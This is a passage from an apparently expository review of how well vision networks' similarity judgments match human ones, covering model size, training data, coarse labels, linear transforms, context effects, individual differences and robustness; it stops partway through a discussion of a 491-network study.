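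The near-zero correlation makes accuracy a poor guide for choosing between competent networks, but the study doesn't show that making a given network more accurate has no effect on its similarities, or that it harms them. Most of the networks were between 70% and 85% accurate, and such a narrow range weakens any correlation. The sample also mixes very different kinds of network. Among those trained on images paired with text, the more accurate ones had lower raw agreement, but the trend turned slightly positive after a linear transform.

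### Does size matter?

Muttenthaler and colleagues found no relation between agreement and the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) when they pooled several families of ImageNet networks. Within single families, agreement rises with the number of parameters in some and falls in others.

Agreement falls with model size most clearly among Vision Transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into patches that they process together. In the AligNet paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained three sizes of ViT to classify ImageNet photographs. Before any training on human judgments, the small one matched 39.3% of the THINGS choices, the middle one 34.9% and the large one 34.8%. The small one also had the highest correlation with people on both multi-arrangement datasets, although the correlations were low (0.08 and 0.14). The same pattern appears in the 2022 study, where a small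 ViT from another source matched 40.3% and a larger one with the same patch size matched 37.5%.

A score of 34.8% is barely above guessing, even though the network classifies ImageNet well. The results on the Levels triplets suggest why. The large ViT agreed with the human majority 93.7% of the time on class-boundary triplets, where two pictures share a category, but only 35.5% of the time on coarse triplets, where all three categories differ. We would expect this gap if the network had pushed all 1,000 classes about equally far apart. Two pictures of one class would then always be the closest pair, while the choice among a lizard, a fern and a cup would be close to random. The classification objective doesn't discourage this spacing, because it rewards separating the lizard from the fern exactly as much as separating it from a snake. A larger network may just come closer to equal spacing.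 This interpretation would also account for the weak link between accuracy and agreement.

If this is right, the downward trend should be specific to classifiers trained this way, and there is some evidence for that. SigLIP learned from images and text, and its larger version, So400m, did slightly better than its base version on THINGS (44.2% against 43.2%) and clearly better on Levels (50.2% against 46.9% on coarse triplets and 90.4% against 82.0% on class-boundary ones). Four increasingly large ResNet versions of CLIP, an earlier network of the same kind, improved steadily but very slightly, scoring 59.9%, 60.4%, 60.9% and 61.1% after a linear transform. Lack of capacity doesn't explain the low raw scores of large ViTs, because larger networks gain more from alignment training.

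"Size does not matter" is therefore roughly right about how much a larger network can improve agreement. Over the sizes in these studies, making a network larger changes the score by about a point in most families and, in the worst case, lowers it by about four or five.

### Does the amount of data matter?

The effect of extra training data on agreement with human similarity judgments depends on whether the data adds variety. ViTs trained on ImageNet-21K, which is larger than the standard 1,000-class ImageNet and has many more classes, had raw scores six to seven points higher than ViTs of the same design trained on the standard set. For example, one base-sized network scored 44.6% with ImageNet-21K and 38.3% with the standard set.

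The gain is also visible after a linear transform. The best network trained on the standard ImageNet reached 56.7%, while networks trained on images and text reached 60% to 61.5%. The text may not explain the difference, because these networks also trained on far more images. A "gigantic" ViT trained on about three billion images with roughly 30,000 class labels and no captions reached 61.2%, so broad coverage with plain labels seems to be enough for a similar gain.

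Beyond that, adding images had very little effect on agreement. The image-text networks were trained on between 400 million and 6.6 billion images, yet their scores all fell within about 1.5 percentage points of each other. VICE, the model of the human judgments, scores 64%. Muttenthaler and colleagues concluded that larger datasets were unlikely to close the gap and that some other kind of supervision would be needed.

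Later networks fit this prediction well. Besides the 61.7% for SigLIP So400m after a linear transform, Muttenthaler and colleagues report 61.0% in the AligNet paper for CapPa, which was trained to write captions. DINOv2, which learned from a large image collection without text or labels, got 60.5%. Its predecessor DINOv1 used a related self-supervised method on ImageNet alone and got 56.8%. Although these training methods are quite different, they all stop at about 61% once the data are broad enough.

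Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested networks trained on EcoSet, a dataset about as large as ImageNet and designed to give networks more humanlike perception. After a linear transform, these networks agreed less with human similarity judgments than those trained on ImageNet. AlexNet (an early and fairly small convolutional network) scored 51.3% when trained on EcoSet and 53.8% when trained on ImageNet. A ResNet-50 trained on EcoSet scored 50.6%, while versions trained on ImageNet with the same standard softmax objective scored between 53.7% and 56.1%.

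In the AligNet paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the comparison on Levels with four architectures and report that EcoSet networks did worse in most settings. The numbers are more even than that:

| Architecture | Coarse: EcoSet / ImageNet | Fine: EcoSet / ImageNet | Class-boundary: EcoSet / ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 42.8% / 38.4% | 44.4% / 44.3% | 55.5% / 49.8% |
| VGG-16 | 42.7% / 40.2% | 45.2% / 50.0% | 60.3% / 64.6% |
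| ResNet-50 | 45.0% / 46.5% | 44.8% / 50.0% | 63.9% / 91.9% |
| Inception v3 | 45.9% / 36.1% | 49.6% / 35.8% | 70.4% / 82.3% |

EcoSet wins six of the twelve comparisons, including three of the four on coarse triplets. It loses by the most on class-boundary triplets, where ImageNet networks have an unfair advantage because the photographs come from ImageNet and its classes define the boundaries. The researchers think EcoSet's weakness most likely comes from its fewer classes, 565 instead of 1,000. If so, training on fewer classes should lower agreement in general.

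### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, found the opposite. They trained hundreds of networks on the same ImageNet photographs and varied only the number of classes. To make the labels, they did the following:

1. They ran all 1.26 million photographs through a network that someone had already trained, such as CLIP, and found the direction along which the representations varied most (the first principal component).
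2. They split the photographs at the median of that direction, which gave two classes.
3. They split them again at the median of the next direction, for four classes, and so on. With $n$ directions there are $2^n$ classes, and they went up to 64.
4. They trained a new network from scratch to predict these labels, with no further contact with the original one.

In CLIP, the first direction separates natural things from manufactured ones. The second separates large cats from fruit on branches, which isn't a split a person would think of.

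Mehta and Bonner then used RSA to compare the networks with a table of similarities derived from the 4.7 million THINGS choices. An AlexNet-style network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes agreed with people more than the same network trained on 1,000 classes, and did so for 82% of the 1,854 objects. It also beat every ready-made network in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. Coarse labels gave similar improvements with three newer architectures. Even when trained on only 10,000 photographs, ten from each ImageNet category, a network with coarse labels agreed with people more than a 1,000-class network trained on about a million.

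The broad classes don't have to come from CLIP, but they do have to be meaningful. The new network might have inherited its similarities from CLIP, because although an eight-class label carries at most three bits of information per photograph, CLIP learned which three bits to use from a huge amount of text. So Mehta and Bonner also tried eight classes made by hand from three distinctions: natural or manufactured, small or large, indoor or outdoor. The network trained on these did worse than the one with CLIP's classes but better than the one with 1,000. Labels from WordNet, a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns, beat the 1,000 classes when there were at least ten of them, but not when there were two, three or four. Classes based on raw pixels, which mostly reflect colour and brightness, gave representations that matched brain recordings even less well than those of an untrained network.

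This doesn't yet show that coarse labels make networks represent objects as people do. Most pairs in the THINGS table come from different categories, so a network that separates the broad groups correctly will score well however it arranges the objects within them. The separate scores for categories such as animals and food don't fix this, because they compare each animal with all the other objects, not just with other animals. Mehta and Bonner accept that fine recognition needs more than a handful of broad distinctions. The comparison with CLIP also uses raw similarities, which understate what CLIP's representations contain. When the researchers used a linear readout to reweight the features and predict brain responses, the eight-class networks came close to the 1,000-class network, but matching it took 32 classes.

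Even so, the result shows that having fewer classes doesn't lower agreement by itself, which rules out the simple explanation for EcoSet. It also fits the idea that 1,000-way training pushes all classes apart regardless of how they are related. With eight classes, lizards and snakes usually share a label, so the objective no longer separates them.

### Why a linear transform changes the ranking

Several of these findings look different before and after a linear transform. A selection of networks from Muttenthaler and colleagues shows how much:

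| Network | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Raw agreement | After transform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 56.5% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50, cosine softmax | ImageNet | 77.9% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | ImageNet, no labels | 74.9% | 42.3% | 51.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet | 75.1% | 37.0% | 51.4% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Images and text | 83.9% | 46.7% | 60.6% |
| ViT-G/14 | Three billion labelled images | 89.0% | 53.9% | 61.2% |

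On raw similarities, AlexNet beats CLIP by almost four points. After the transform it trails by almost seven.

For example, suppose a network has two features, one for "animal" (1 or −1) and one for "green background" (3 or −3). A lizard on a leaf is $(1, 3)$, a dog on a carpet is $(1, -3)$ and a fern is $(-1, 3)$. The cosine similarity is 0.8 for lizard and fern and −0.8 for lizard and dog, so the dog is the odd one out. Now multiply the first feature by 3 and divide the second by 3. The lizard becomes $(3, 1)$, the dog $(3, -1)$ and the fern $(-3, 1)$. The two similarities swap, so the fern is now the odd one out. Reweighting works here because the network already had the "animal" feature but gave it too little weight. It could not help a network that lacked the feature.

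Raw agreement thus depends on which features a network has and how heavily each is weighted, while agreement after the transform depends mostly on which features it has. That would explain why broad training data matter most after the transform, and why differences between objectives tend to shrink. Some gaps remain, though, as a ResNet-50 trained with squared error still scored about six points below the standard one, and the contrastive methods kept a lead of four to six points over the non-contrastive ones.

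In classifiers trained with the standard objective, the class scores agree with people better than the layer just before them, but after a linear transform the earlier layer nearly always agrees better. The final step of a classifier is itself a kind of reweighting. It emphasizes features that distinguish the classes and probably loses others that a transform could have used.

Muttenthaler and colleagues' breakdown by VICE dimension shows which features the networks lack. A linear readout could recover the dimensions that matter most to people, such as food and animals, from most networks. Less important dimensions were harder to recover, especially sports equipment and objects with a royal theme in ImageNet networks. Networks with larger training sets did far better on both. Raw scores had no such clear order. On vehicles, for example, ResNets trained with cosine softmax scored highest and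 the image-text networks were among the worst.

The average can also obscure which triplets a network gets wrong. On triplets where people almost always agreed on the answer, ImageNet networks were wrong 10% to 30% of the time, while image-text networks made almost no mistakes, even without a transform. The image-text networks' modest raw scores therefore come from triplets on which people are less certain.

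### Agreement about appearance

The results change again when models are compared with human judgments of how alike two images look. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) used the TID2013 dataset to test ViTs from a public collection of more than 50,000. TID2013 has 25 photographs, each with 24 kinds of distortion at five strengths, and human ratings of the results. The study measured how far each distortion moved a photograph's representation and correlated those distances with the ratings.

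ViTs agreed with people less when they were larger, had seen each training image more often, or were trained with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) or stronger regularization. More accurate networks also agreed less. Increasing the number of different training images from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference when the total number of images seen stayed the same.

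On THINGS, by contrast, ViTs trained on the larger ImageNet-21K did clearly better. A network needs nearly opposite properties to do well on the two tests. In TID2013, both images show the same scene and people rate how visible the damage is. A classifier that ignored all damage would place both images at the same point, which is ideal for naming the object but useless for predicting the ratings. Augmentation trains a network to ignore such changes, so it unsurprisingly lowers the TID2013 score. In THINGS, the images show different objects, so ignoring noise or blur does not lower the score. A statement like "training longer makes networks less humanlike" therefore needs to specify the kind of similarity.

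Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the objective more finely than anyone had in the earlier comparisons. Discriminative training teaches a network which label goes with an image, $p(y \mid x)$. Generative training teaches it which images are likely in the first place, $p(x)$. They used a type of network that can do both with the same parameters, and trained 11 versions to maximize

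$$\alpha \, r \, \mathcal{L}_G + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_D,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_G$ and $\mathcal{L}_D$ are the average log-probabilities for the generative and discriminative tasks and $r$ rescales the first so that both have a comparable influence. At $\alpha = 0$ training is purely discriminative, and at $\alpha = 1$ purely generative.

Six benchmarks compared the networks with people: the distorted image patches of BAPPS, judgments of surface gloss, uncertainty about ambiguous images, error patterns on altered images, the use of shape over texture, and the image regions that matter for recognition. The networks always matched people best at an intermediate $\alpha$, from about 0.3 for image regions to 0.8 for uncertainty.

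The gloss result is a good argument for controlled comparisons. In an earlier study, a generative network predicted people's gloss judgments better than a ResNet, which the researchers took as support for generative learning. Chang Ortega and colleagues held the architecture fixed and found that purely discriminative training did better than purely generative training, and that an even mix of the two did better than either.

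The claim that neither extreme is ever best is less impressive than it sounds, because a purely generative network never learns the labels and is bound to do badly on any benchmark that scores its choice of class. The network relied more and more on shape as $\alpha$ grew, until it could no longer classify. The study supports the importance of the objective, but it doesn't show that a mixture would help on THINGS, because none of the six benchmarks tests similarity between different objects. Chang Ortega and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Linhardt and colleagues that latent diffusion image generators do no better than ordinary ImageNet classifiers on odd-one-out tasks.

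### Multimodal language models

Models that process text and images together can do the odd-one-out task in words. In the AligNet paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues showed two of Google's models the three pictures of each Levels triplet, one after another, and asked which was least similar to the others. The table sets their answers beside vision networks with no training on human judgments:

| Model | Coarse | Fine | Class-boundary |
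|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.0% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
| DINOv1 | 52.4% | 62.9% | 90.1% |
| SigLIP So400m | 50.2% | 57.3% | 90.4% |
| ViT-L | 35.5% | 40.8% | 93.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest coarse score here, and it also improves most over 2.0 Flash on coarse triplets. But a linear transform fitted to the THINGS choices raises SigLIP So400m's coarse score to 68.0%. The two scores aren't fully comparable, because Gemini answers in words, and its answers depend on how it interprets the question as well as on its representations.

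*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) reports newer models' scores on an odd-one-out test. Two large general models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 57.6% and 62.0%. DreamSim, a much smaller network built to measure image similarity, scored 50.5%. The paper's own specialised model, which is fairly small at 8 billion parameters, scored highest of the four at 65.0%. These scores can't be compared with those from Levels.

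E, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, provide the most direct test of size in this kind of model. They trained three versions of the open model Qwen3-VL, with about 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, to pick the odd one out and explain the choice using the dimensions behind people's choices. On 453,642 held-out THINGS triplets, all three scored between 56.2% and 57.0%, several points below a linear transform of CLIP. The largest version uses only part of its parameters on any one input, so the real difference in size is smaller than it looks.

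## Does a high agreement score show that a network represents objects as people do?

After a linear transform, a CLIP network trained on captioned images and a gigantic ViT trained on labelled ones both match about 61% of the human choices on THINGS, where the best possible score is about 67%. Both networks may have learned something close to the human representation, or fitting the transform, which has hundreds of thousands of adjustable entries, could have made two quite different networks look alike.

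### A test with a known answer

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tried the method on cases where they knew the right answer. If one of the networks had produced the judgments itself, would it get the highest score? They took 20 networks with different architectures and training objectives and did the following:

1. They fitted a transform for each network to about 4.5 million THINGS choices.
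2. They adjusted each fitted network's temperature until its answers varied as much as people's do. In a set of 1,000 triplets that about 30 people had each judged, a person's answer matched the majority of the others 67.8% of the time, and this was the target.
3. They picked one fitted network as the source and drew artificial answers from its probabilities, one for each of a new set of random triplets.
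4. They went back to the 20 original networks and fitted a new transform for each of them to the artificial answers. The source got no head start, since it also had to begin from its original representation.
5. They scored all 20 on artificial answers about pictures that they had not used for fitting, and checked whether the source came first.

For each amount of data, they ran this 30 times with each network as the source, for a total of 600 simulated experiments. Guessing would identify the source 5% of the time. With a few thousand triplets for fitting, the source came first in less than 20% of the experiments, and with 100,000 in less than half. Even with 4.2 million triplets, it came first in less than 80%, and by then more data made little difference.

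A real experiment is harder than this, because none of the candidates is a human brain. The success rate also depends on the candidates, and it levelled off near 70% when Avitan and Golan added ten more networks, most of them trained on images and text. They then checked only whether the winner was the same kind of network as the source. The two shared a kind of training objective (labels, self-supervision or image-text pairs) 73.7% of the time and a kind of architecture (convolutional or ViT) 70.3% of the time, where chance is about 50%. Coming first after a linear transform is therefore weak evidence for a network's objective or architecture. Comparisons that change one thing at a time, or that average over many networks, depend less on a single winner.

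A CLIP version of ResNet-50 often came first on answers that another network had produced, while four of the 20 networks had an average rank below second place on their own answers. The number of adjustable entries doesn't explain these mistakes, because cutting every network down to 500 features didn't help. They depended more on how far the transform had to move a network's similarities to fit people's. Avitan and Golan measured this as one minus the correlation between the similarities before and after fitting. It was 0.17 for the CLIP network and 0.62 for Inception-ResNet-V2, one of the networks that the method often failed to identify. A network whose similarities have moved a long way produces answers that look human and have little to do with its original representation, so another network that was close to people from the start can predict those answers better. Networks whose fitted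 representations spread over many dimensions were also harder to identify.

The networks that predicted people best after fitting tended to have humanlike similarities beforehand, so the score gives some information about the original network. But fitting also moves all 20 networks towards the same similarities and removes much of the difference between them.

### Better predictions, weaker comparisons

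A stricter fit leaves more of the original network in place. Avitan and Golan compared four levels of flexibility on the real THINGS choices. For a network with $p$ features, the results across the 20 networks were:

| Fit | Adjustable numbers | Average accuracy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 43.2% | 36.9% | 53.7% |
| One weight per feature | $p$ | 49.4% | 39.9% | 55.8% |
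| Matrix with 30 columns | $30p$ | 55.7% | 51.2% | 59.4% |
| Full matrix | $p^2$ | 55.5% | 50.7% | 59.6% |

The gap between the best and worst network shrinks from 17 points to 9. Without a fit, one large ViT classifier beats the CLIP ResNet-50 by six points, but with a full matrix the two are practically tied. Avitan and Golan repeated the simulations at different levels of flexibility and found the same trade-off. With more flexible fits, the networks predicted people's judgments better, but the source came first less often. There seems to be little reason to use a full matrix on these data, since 30 columns predict just as well.

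Fitting can still be useful, because a network could have all the features people use but weight them differently. A raw score would then place it below a network that lacks some of them. In a simulation without fitting, the source is bound to come first given enough test triplets, because it reproduces its own probabilities exactly. That result applies to human judgments only if people's similarities are the raw similarities of some network, which is very unlikely.

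People don't match each other exactly either. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing networks with brains using the strictest class of mappings that still predicts one individual's neural responses from another's as accurately as possible. If matching two brains takes a linear mapping, it would be unfair to hold a network to a stricter one. The paper also argues for mapping in both directions, from network to brain and from brain to network, because that is how one would compare two brains. The proposal concerns neural recordings, but the same rule could apply to similarity judgments.

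Avitan and Golan likewise want to constrain the fit, for example by using information about how people differ, or by requiring features to be non-negative so that they can't cancel each other out. They also recommend using networks that need less fitting, and running simulations like theirs to check whether an experiment can distinguish the networks it compares. Finally, they suggest using pictures from a different distribution, or pictures selected because the networks' predictions conflict, since networks that agree on ordinary photographs may disagree on these.

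### Similarity depends on context

The transform, however flexible, gives each image one fixed vector, so the similarity between two images doesn't depend on what else is in view. Human judgments of similarity do seem to depend on it. In *Features of Similarity*, Amos Tversky (1977) asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Tversky thought that people group the options and then give more weight to the features that separate the groups. Across 20 such comparisons, the average shift was 9 percentage points.

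A simpler explanation for much of the Austria result is that Norway took votes from Sweden. Together they got 40%, compared with 49% for Sweden when Norway wasn't an option. With 35 people in each group, that difference is about three people. In *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, Evers and Lakens (2014) repeated two of Tversky's experiments with larger samples and a preregistered plan, and found an average shift of 4.75%. But when people ranked all the options, so that similar options couldn't split the vote, their combined analysis found no remaining effect.

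Context may still matter if its effects can go in opposite directions. Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues (2022), in *Context effects in similarity judgments*, showed 210 people a target spiral and asked which of three others was most like it. One option was smaller than the target, another was larger by the same amount, and the third varied. When the third spiral was about as good a match as the option on its side of the target (smaller or larger), choices shifted from that option to the one on the other side. When the third spiral was a clearly worse match, choices shifted toward the option on its side. Similar options splitting the vote could explain the loss but not the gain. An experiment that mixes the two situations might find no effect on average.

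People's choices can change with the third object even if the similarities stay the same. *Valence as principal dimension of the semantic space in primary progressive aphasia*, which used triads of words, gives the example of cow and dolphin with either "music" or "calf" as the third word. People would probably pair the cow with the dolphin in the first case and with the calf in the second. A network with fixed vectors can do the same if it places the cow nearer to the calf than to the dolphin. On THINGS, VICE, which gives each object a single list of features, predicts about 64% of the choices, so letting similarities depend on the third object could add only about three percentage points.

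The picture changes when people judge three images in light of a fourth. Psychologists such as Tversky had long explained context effects by a change in the weights of features, and computer vision researchers took up the idea about a decade ago: *Contextual Visual Similarity* (2016) used an additional image to set the weights, and *Context Embedding Networks* (2017) modelled both the other pictures on the screen and the habits of the person judging. Born and colleagues applied it to recent networks using triplets from ImageNet-HSJ, each with a query picture as context. They first transform each image's representation and scale it to length 1, $\tilde{x}_i = (Wx_i + b)/\|Wx_i + b\|$. The similarity of images $i$ and $j$ in context $c$ is then

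$$s_{ij|c} = \tilde{x}_i^\top A_c\, \tilde{x}_j, \qquad A_c = B_c^\top B_c.$$

A trained layer computes the matrix $B_c$ from the representation of the context image. If $A_c$ were always the identity matrix, the formula would give ordinary cosine similarity and the context would have no effect. Since $B_c$ has only 16 or 32 rows, images can count as similar in only a few directions for each context.

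Suppose the triplet of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart is described by only two features, "animal" and "vehicle". The dog is $(1, 0)$, the canoe is $(0, 1)$ and the cart, which is a bit of both, is $(0.71, 0.71)$. Without context, the cart has a similarity of 0.71 to each of the others. If a picture of a deer produces an $A_c$ with 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal, the similarity of cart and dog rises to 2.84 and that of cart and canoe falls to 0.18, so the canoe becomes the odd one out. People also chose the canoe. Born and colleagues' actual model picks the canoe when it uses the context, while the version without context picks the dog.

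They tested three networks, each in its original form and in a version already trained on human judgments with AligNet:

| Network | No fit | Fixed transform | With context |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 53.6% | 59.0% | 65.7% |
| DINOv2 with AligNet | 57.7% | 59.8% | 68.7% |
| SigLIP | 47.1% | 58.2% | 68.2% |
| SigLIP with AligNet | 57.1% | 59.5% | 68.5% |
| ViT | 38.6% | 46.0% | 53.9% |
| ViT with AligNet | 57.9% | 58.5% | 67.2% |

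The paper's headline gain of up to 15% is relative. For the AligNet versions, it amounts to about nine percentage points over a fixed transform, which itself adds at most 2.4 points. AligNet training thus seems to have already provided most of the improvement a fixed transform can give on this task, but hardly any of the improvement that comes from context.

It is unclear how much of the gain reflects human context effects. Because of how Born and colleagues built the triplets, a network with fixed vectors could also do well by picking the image least like the query. However, they compared their model only with versions that ignore the query. The layer that produces $B_c$ also has at least 16 times as many weights as $W$. The researchers split the data by trial rather than by picture, so most of the test pictures had probably appeared in training.

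The wording of the question can change the answers too. Tversky asked one group which of two pairs of countries was more similar and another group which was more different. In the first group, 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal, and in the second group, 70% chose the same pair. Tversky argued that people attend more to shared features when judging similarity and more to distinguishing features when judging difference. People picked the odd one out for THINGS and the most similar pictures for ImageNet-HSJ, so the two sets of judgments might differ even for the same images.

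Such effects can carry over into training. In *Context Effects in Similarity Judgments Impact AI-Human Visual Representation Alignment*, Daggett, Del Sordo and colleagues (2026) trained vision models on judgments of pathology images and household items, and varied the context in which people made the judgments. The models' performance differed widely between contexts, but the conference abstract gives no figures.

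### Whose similarities?

People's similarity judgments have a good deal in common. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur et al., 2013) compared 16 people's judgments of the same pictures. The judgments were significantly correlated for all but two of the 120 pairs of people. One person arranged the objects by shape instead of category, and that person's similarities were closer to those of simple models based on image features than to other people's.

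Averaging people's similarity ratings can produce a set of ratings that matches no one person's judgments. *MM-MDS*, a database of similarity ratings for 240 kinds of object, illustrates this with teddy bears. Some people may compare the bears by colour, and others by posture or whether they are wearing clothes. Pooling the ratings gives a space with all these dimensions, although each person probably used only a few. A network that matched the pooled ratings perfectly would represent more about the bears than any individual rater took into account.

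Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments*, tested whether a model of the average person also captures individuals. Eight people had each arranged the same 100 photographs by similarity. To adapt DreamSim, a network trained on pooled judgments, to each person, the researchers kept it frozen and learned one weight for each of its 1,792 features:

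$$S_k(i,j) = \cos(w_k \odot e_i,\; w_k \odot e_j).$$

Here $e_i$ is DreamSim's representation of image $i$, $w_k$ contains person $k$'s weights, and $\odot$ multiplies the two entry by entry. A penalty keeps the weights near 1. Chong and colleagues used either the original DreamSim or the personal versions to fine-tune models that predict each person's brain activity. Training on the original brought these models' similarities closer to people's judgments, but the models still didn't reproduce which people made similar judgments. Training on the personal versions did better on both measures. The test included only eight people, but it shows that average agreement can improve without the models capturing how individuals differ.

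How much modelling individuals improves predictions depends on the people and the pictures. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) includes a dataset of 100 faces photographed under controlled conditions, where 98% of the participants were White. For this dataset, personal weights learned from 20 triplets improved predictions by only 0.007 to 0.009. The improvement was about ten times as large in another face dataset, AVFS. So low variation within a uniform group doesn't show that people in general agree.

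Evidence on cultural differences is thinner. Hebart and colleagues explain that the THINGS objects represent the vocabulary of American English, so the selection of objects already has a cultural slant. Evers and Lakens obtained data from an earlier study in which Chinese and Australian participants picked the drawn face most like a neutral one. Across both versions of the task, 22% of the 60 Chinese participants and 42% of the 65 Australians chose a particular frowning face. Language may also play a part. *Grammatical Gender Influences Semantic Categorization and Implicit Cognition in Polish* used triads of nouns in which two shared a grammatical gender and the third did not, though pictures may leave less room for such effects than words do. *Human Non-linguistic Vocal Repertoire* cites earlier work on household utensils in which direct comparisons of the objects varied less across languages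 than their names did. Cultural differences in the THINGS choices could therefore be modest, but these studies don't measure them.

### Consequences for the link with robustness

Suppose that, across many networks, those with higher agreement after a linear transform are also more robust. Random errors in the agreement scores would make this correlation look weaker than it is. Avitan and Golan's simulations suggest that the errors are partly systematic, which could also make the correlation look stronger. If the networks that rank first in agreement too often are robust for some other reason, such as broader training data, their robustness would be wrongly attributed to agreement.

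The transform is also not part of the deployed network. A network may contain humanlike features but give them little weight when it classifies a picture, in which case a high score after fitting is weak evidence of how it will handle unfamiliar images. Researchers who claim a link with robustness therefore need to specify whether they mean the network's own similarities or the best ones obtainable by fitting a transform.

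Differences between people's similarity judgments narrow down which similarities could matter for robustness. The person who sorted pictures by shape presumably recognises a dog in fog as well as anyone else. If people who judge similarity differently have equally robust vision, the details they disagree on can't be what makes it robust. The structure they share, such as the separation of animals from plants, is a better candidate. Getting the broad groups right may therefore improve a network's robustness more than raising its agreement score the last few points to the noise ceiling.

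Context could also matter because people may rely more on shape when a sketch has no colour or texture, much as Born and colleagues' model changes its weights when shown a deer. Matching people's average similarities for clear photographs would not teach a network to make that adjustment. Judgments of the altered pictures would be more informative. *From photos to sketches* collected odd-one-out choices separately for different types of depiction. Researchers can use data like these to check whether a network that matches people's judgments of photographs also matches their judgments of drawings.

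## Are networks that agree more with people also more robust?

Existing networks that agree more with people tend to be slightly more robust to distribution shift. The relation is weak, depends on how researchers measure agreement and robustness, and often disappears for adversarial robustness. Researchers didn't deliberately change the networks' similarities in these comparisons, so the results can't show whether agreement makes a network robust.

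### A theory of learning from few examples

*Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning* (Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) reports the largest comparison. It starts from a theory of few-shot learning, where a network learns a new class from only a few labelled examples. A teacher (people) instructs a student (the network). Both know the same $n$ objects, but only the teacher can see a new one. The teacher describes it by answering questions such as "Is it closer to the snake than to the fern?", and the student uses each answer to rule out part of its own representation space.

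If teacher and student represent the known objects in the same way, the student needs on the order of $d \log n$ answers to place the new object in a space with $d$ dimensions. Now suppose they disagree on a share $\epsilon$ of these questions. From the student's point of view, that share of the answers is wrong, and it can't tell which ones. This is the same problem as sending messages over a line that flips each bit with probability $\epsilon$. Each answer then carries only

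$$C = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

bits of useful information, and the number of answers needed grows to the order of $d \log n / C$.

With 10% disagreement, $C$ is 0.53, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as with perfect agreement. With 30% disagreement it needs 8.4 times as many, and at 50% the answers are useless. Beyond that point they become useful again, because a student that knows most answers are reversed can reverse them back. At 90% disagreement it needs 1.9 times as many answers, just as at 10%. A graph of learning performance against agreement is therefore U-shaped, with the lowest point at 50% agreement. (These questions have only two possible answers, so 50% is what guessing gives. In the odd-one-out task it is one third.)

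The left side of the U is hard to apply to real networks because it requires a network that gets most comparisons wrong. Even the large ViT that matched only 34.8% of the THINGS choices did slightly better than guessing. The theory also assumes that disagreements are spread at random. If a network places all lizards near leaves but is right about everything else, its overall rate of disagreement poorly predicts how quickly it would learn a new dog breed.

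Sucholutsky and Griffiths extend the theory to distribution shift, which they model as a movement of the class centres, and predict another U-shaped relationship between agreement and robustness. For adversarial examples, they predict that robustness rises steadily with agreement. They define an adversarial example as the object on which teacher and student disagree most, and show that this maximum disagreement is smaller, on average, when the two agree more overall. However, the proof treats the candidate objects as random draws, whereas a real attacker searches through tiny changes to one image. The proof therefore doesn't answer the objection that judgments about lizards and snakes provide no information about where a network's weak spots are.

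### Results for 491 networks

To test the theory, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 publicly available networks with over 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people, covering the six picture sets of Peterson and colleagues. Only one set mixes categories, so the average score mostly reflects fine distinctions within a category. They scored agreement with Pearson correlation, Spearman correlation and the share of matching triplet answers. The last two ranked the networks almost identically, with a correlation of 0.992.

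To test few-shot learning, they froze each network and fitted readouts on CIFAR-100, using between 1 and 80 pictures per class. The five networks with the highest agreement did far better than the five closest to the average, regardless of the number of pictures. Agreement predicted about 20% of the variance in learning from a single picture per class. The relation was weaker on pictures of clothing and weaker still on handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs people had judged.

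They measured robustness on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, a set of black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. They describe the ImageNet-A results as adversarial robustness, but all three tests measure OOD robustness. The table shows average accuracy for three groups of five networks. The first figure in each cell is for groups chosen by Pearson correlation and the second is for groups chosen by triplet agreement.

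| Test set | Highest agreement | Closest to average | Lowest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 59.9% / 44.6% | 10.3% / 18.4% | 30.9% / 30.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 61.6% / 54.3% | 39.2% / 41.8% | 51.3% / 50.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.1% / 40.3% | 26.9% / 29.9% | 38.1% / 37.0% |

These differences are large, but each figure is based on only five of the 491 networks, and the groups may also differ in accuracy on ImageNet itself. That accuracy has a correlation of 0.81 to 0.86 with accuracy on these three test sets, so a group of better classifiers would do better on all three regardless of how closely its similarities matched human judgments.

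Across all the networks, the relation is much weaker. To test for a U, the researchers measured how far each network's agreement $x$ was from the average $\mu$, in standard deviations, and squared the result:

$$z^2 = \left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2.$$

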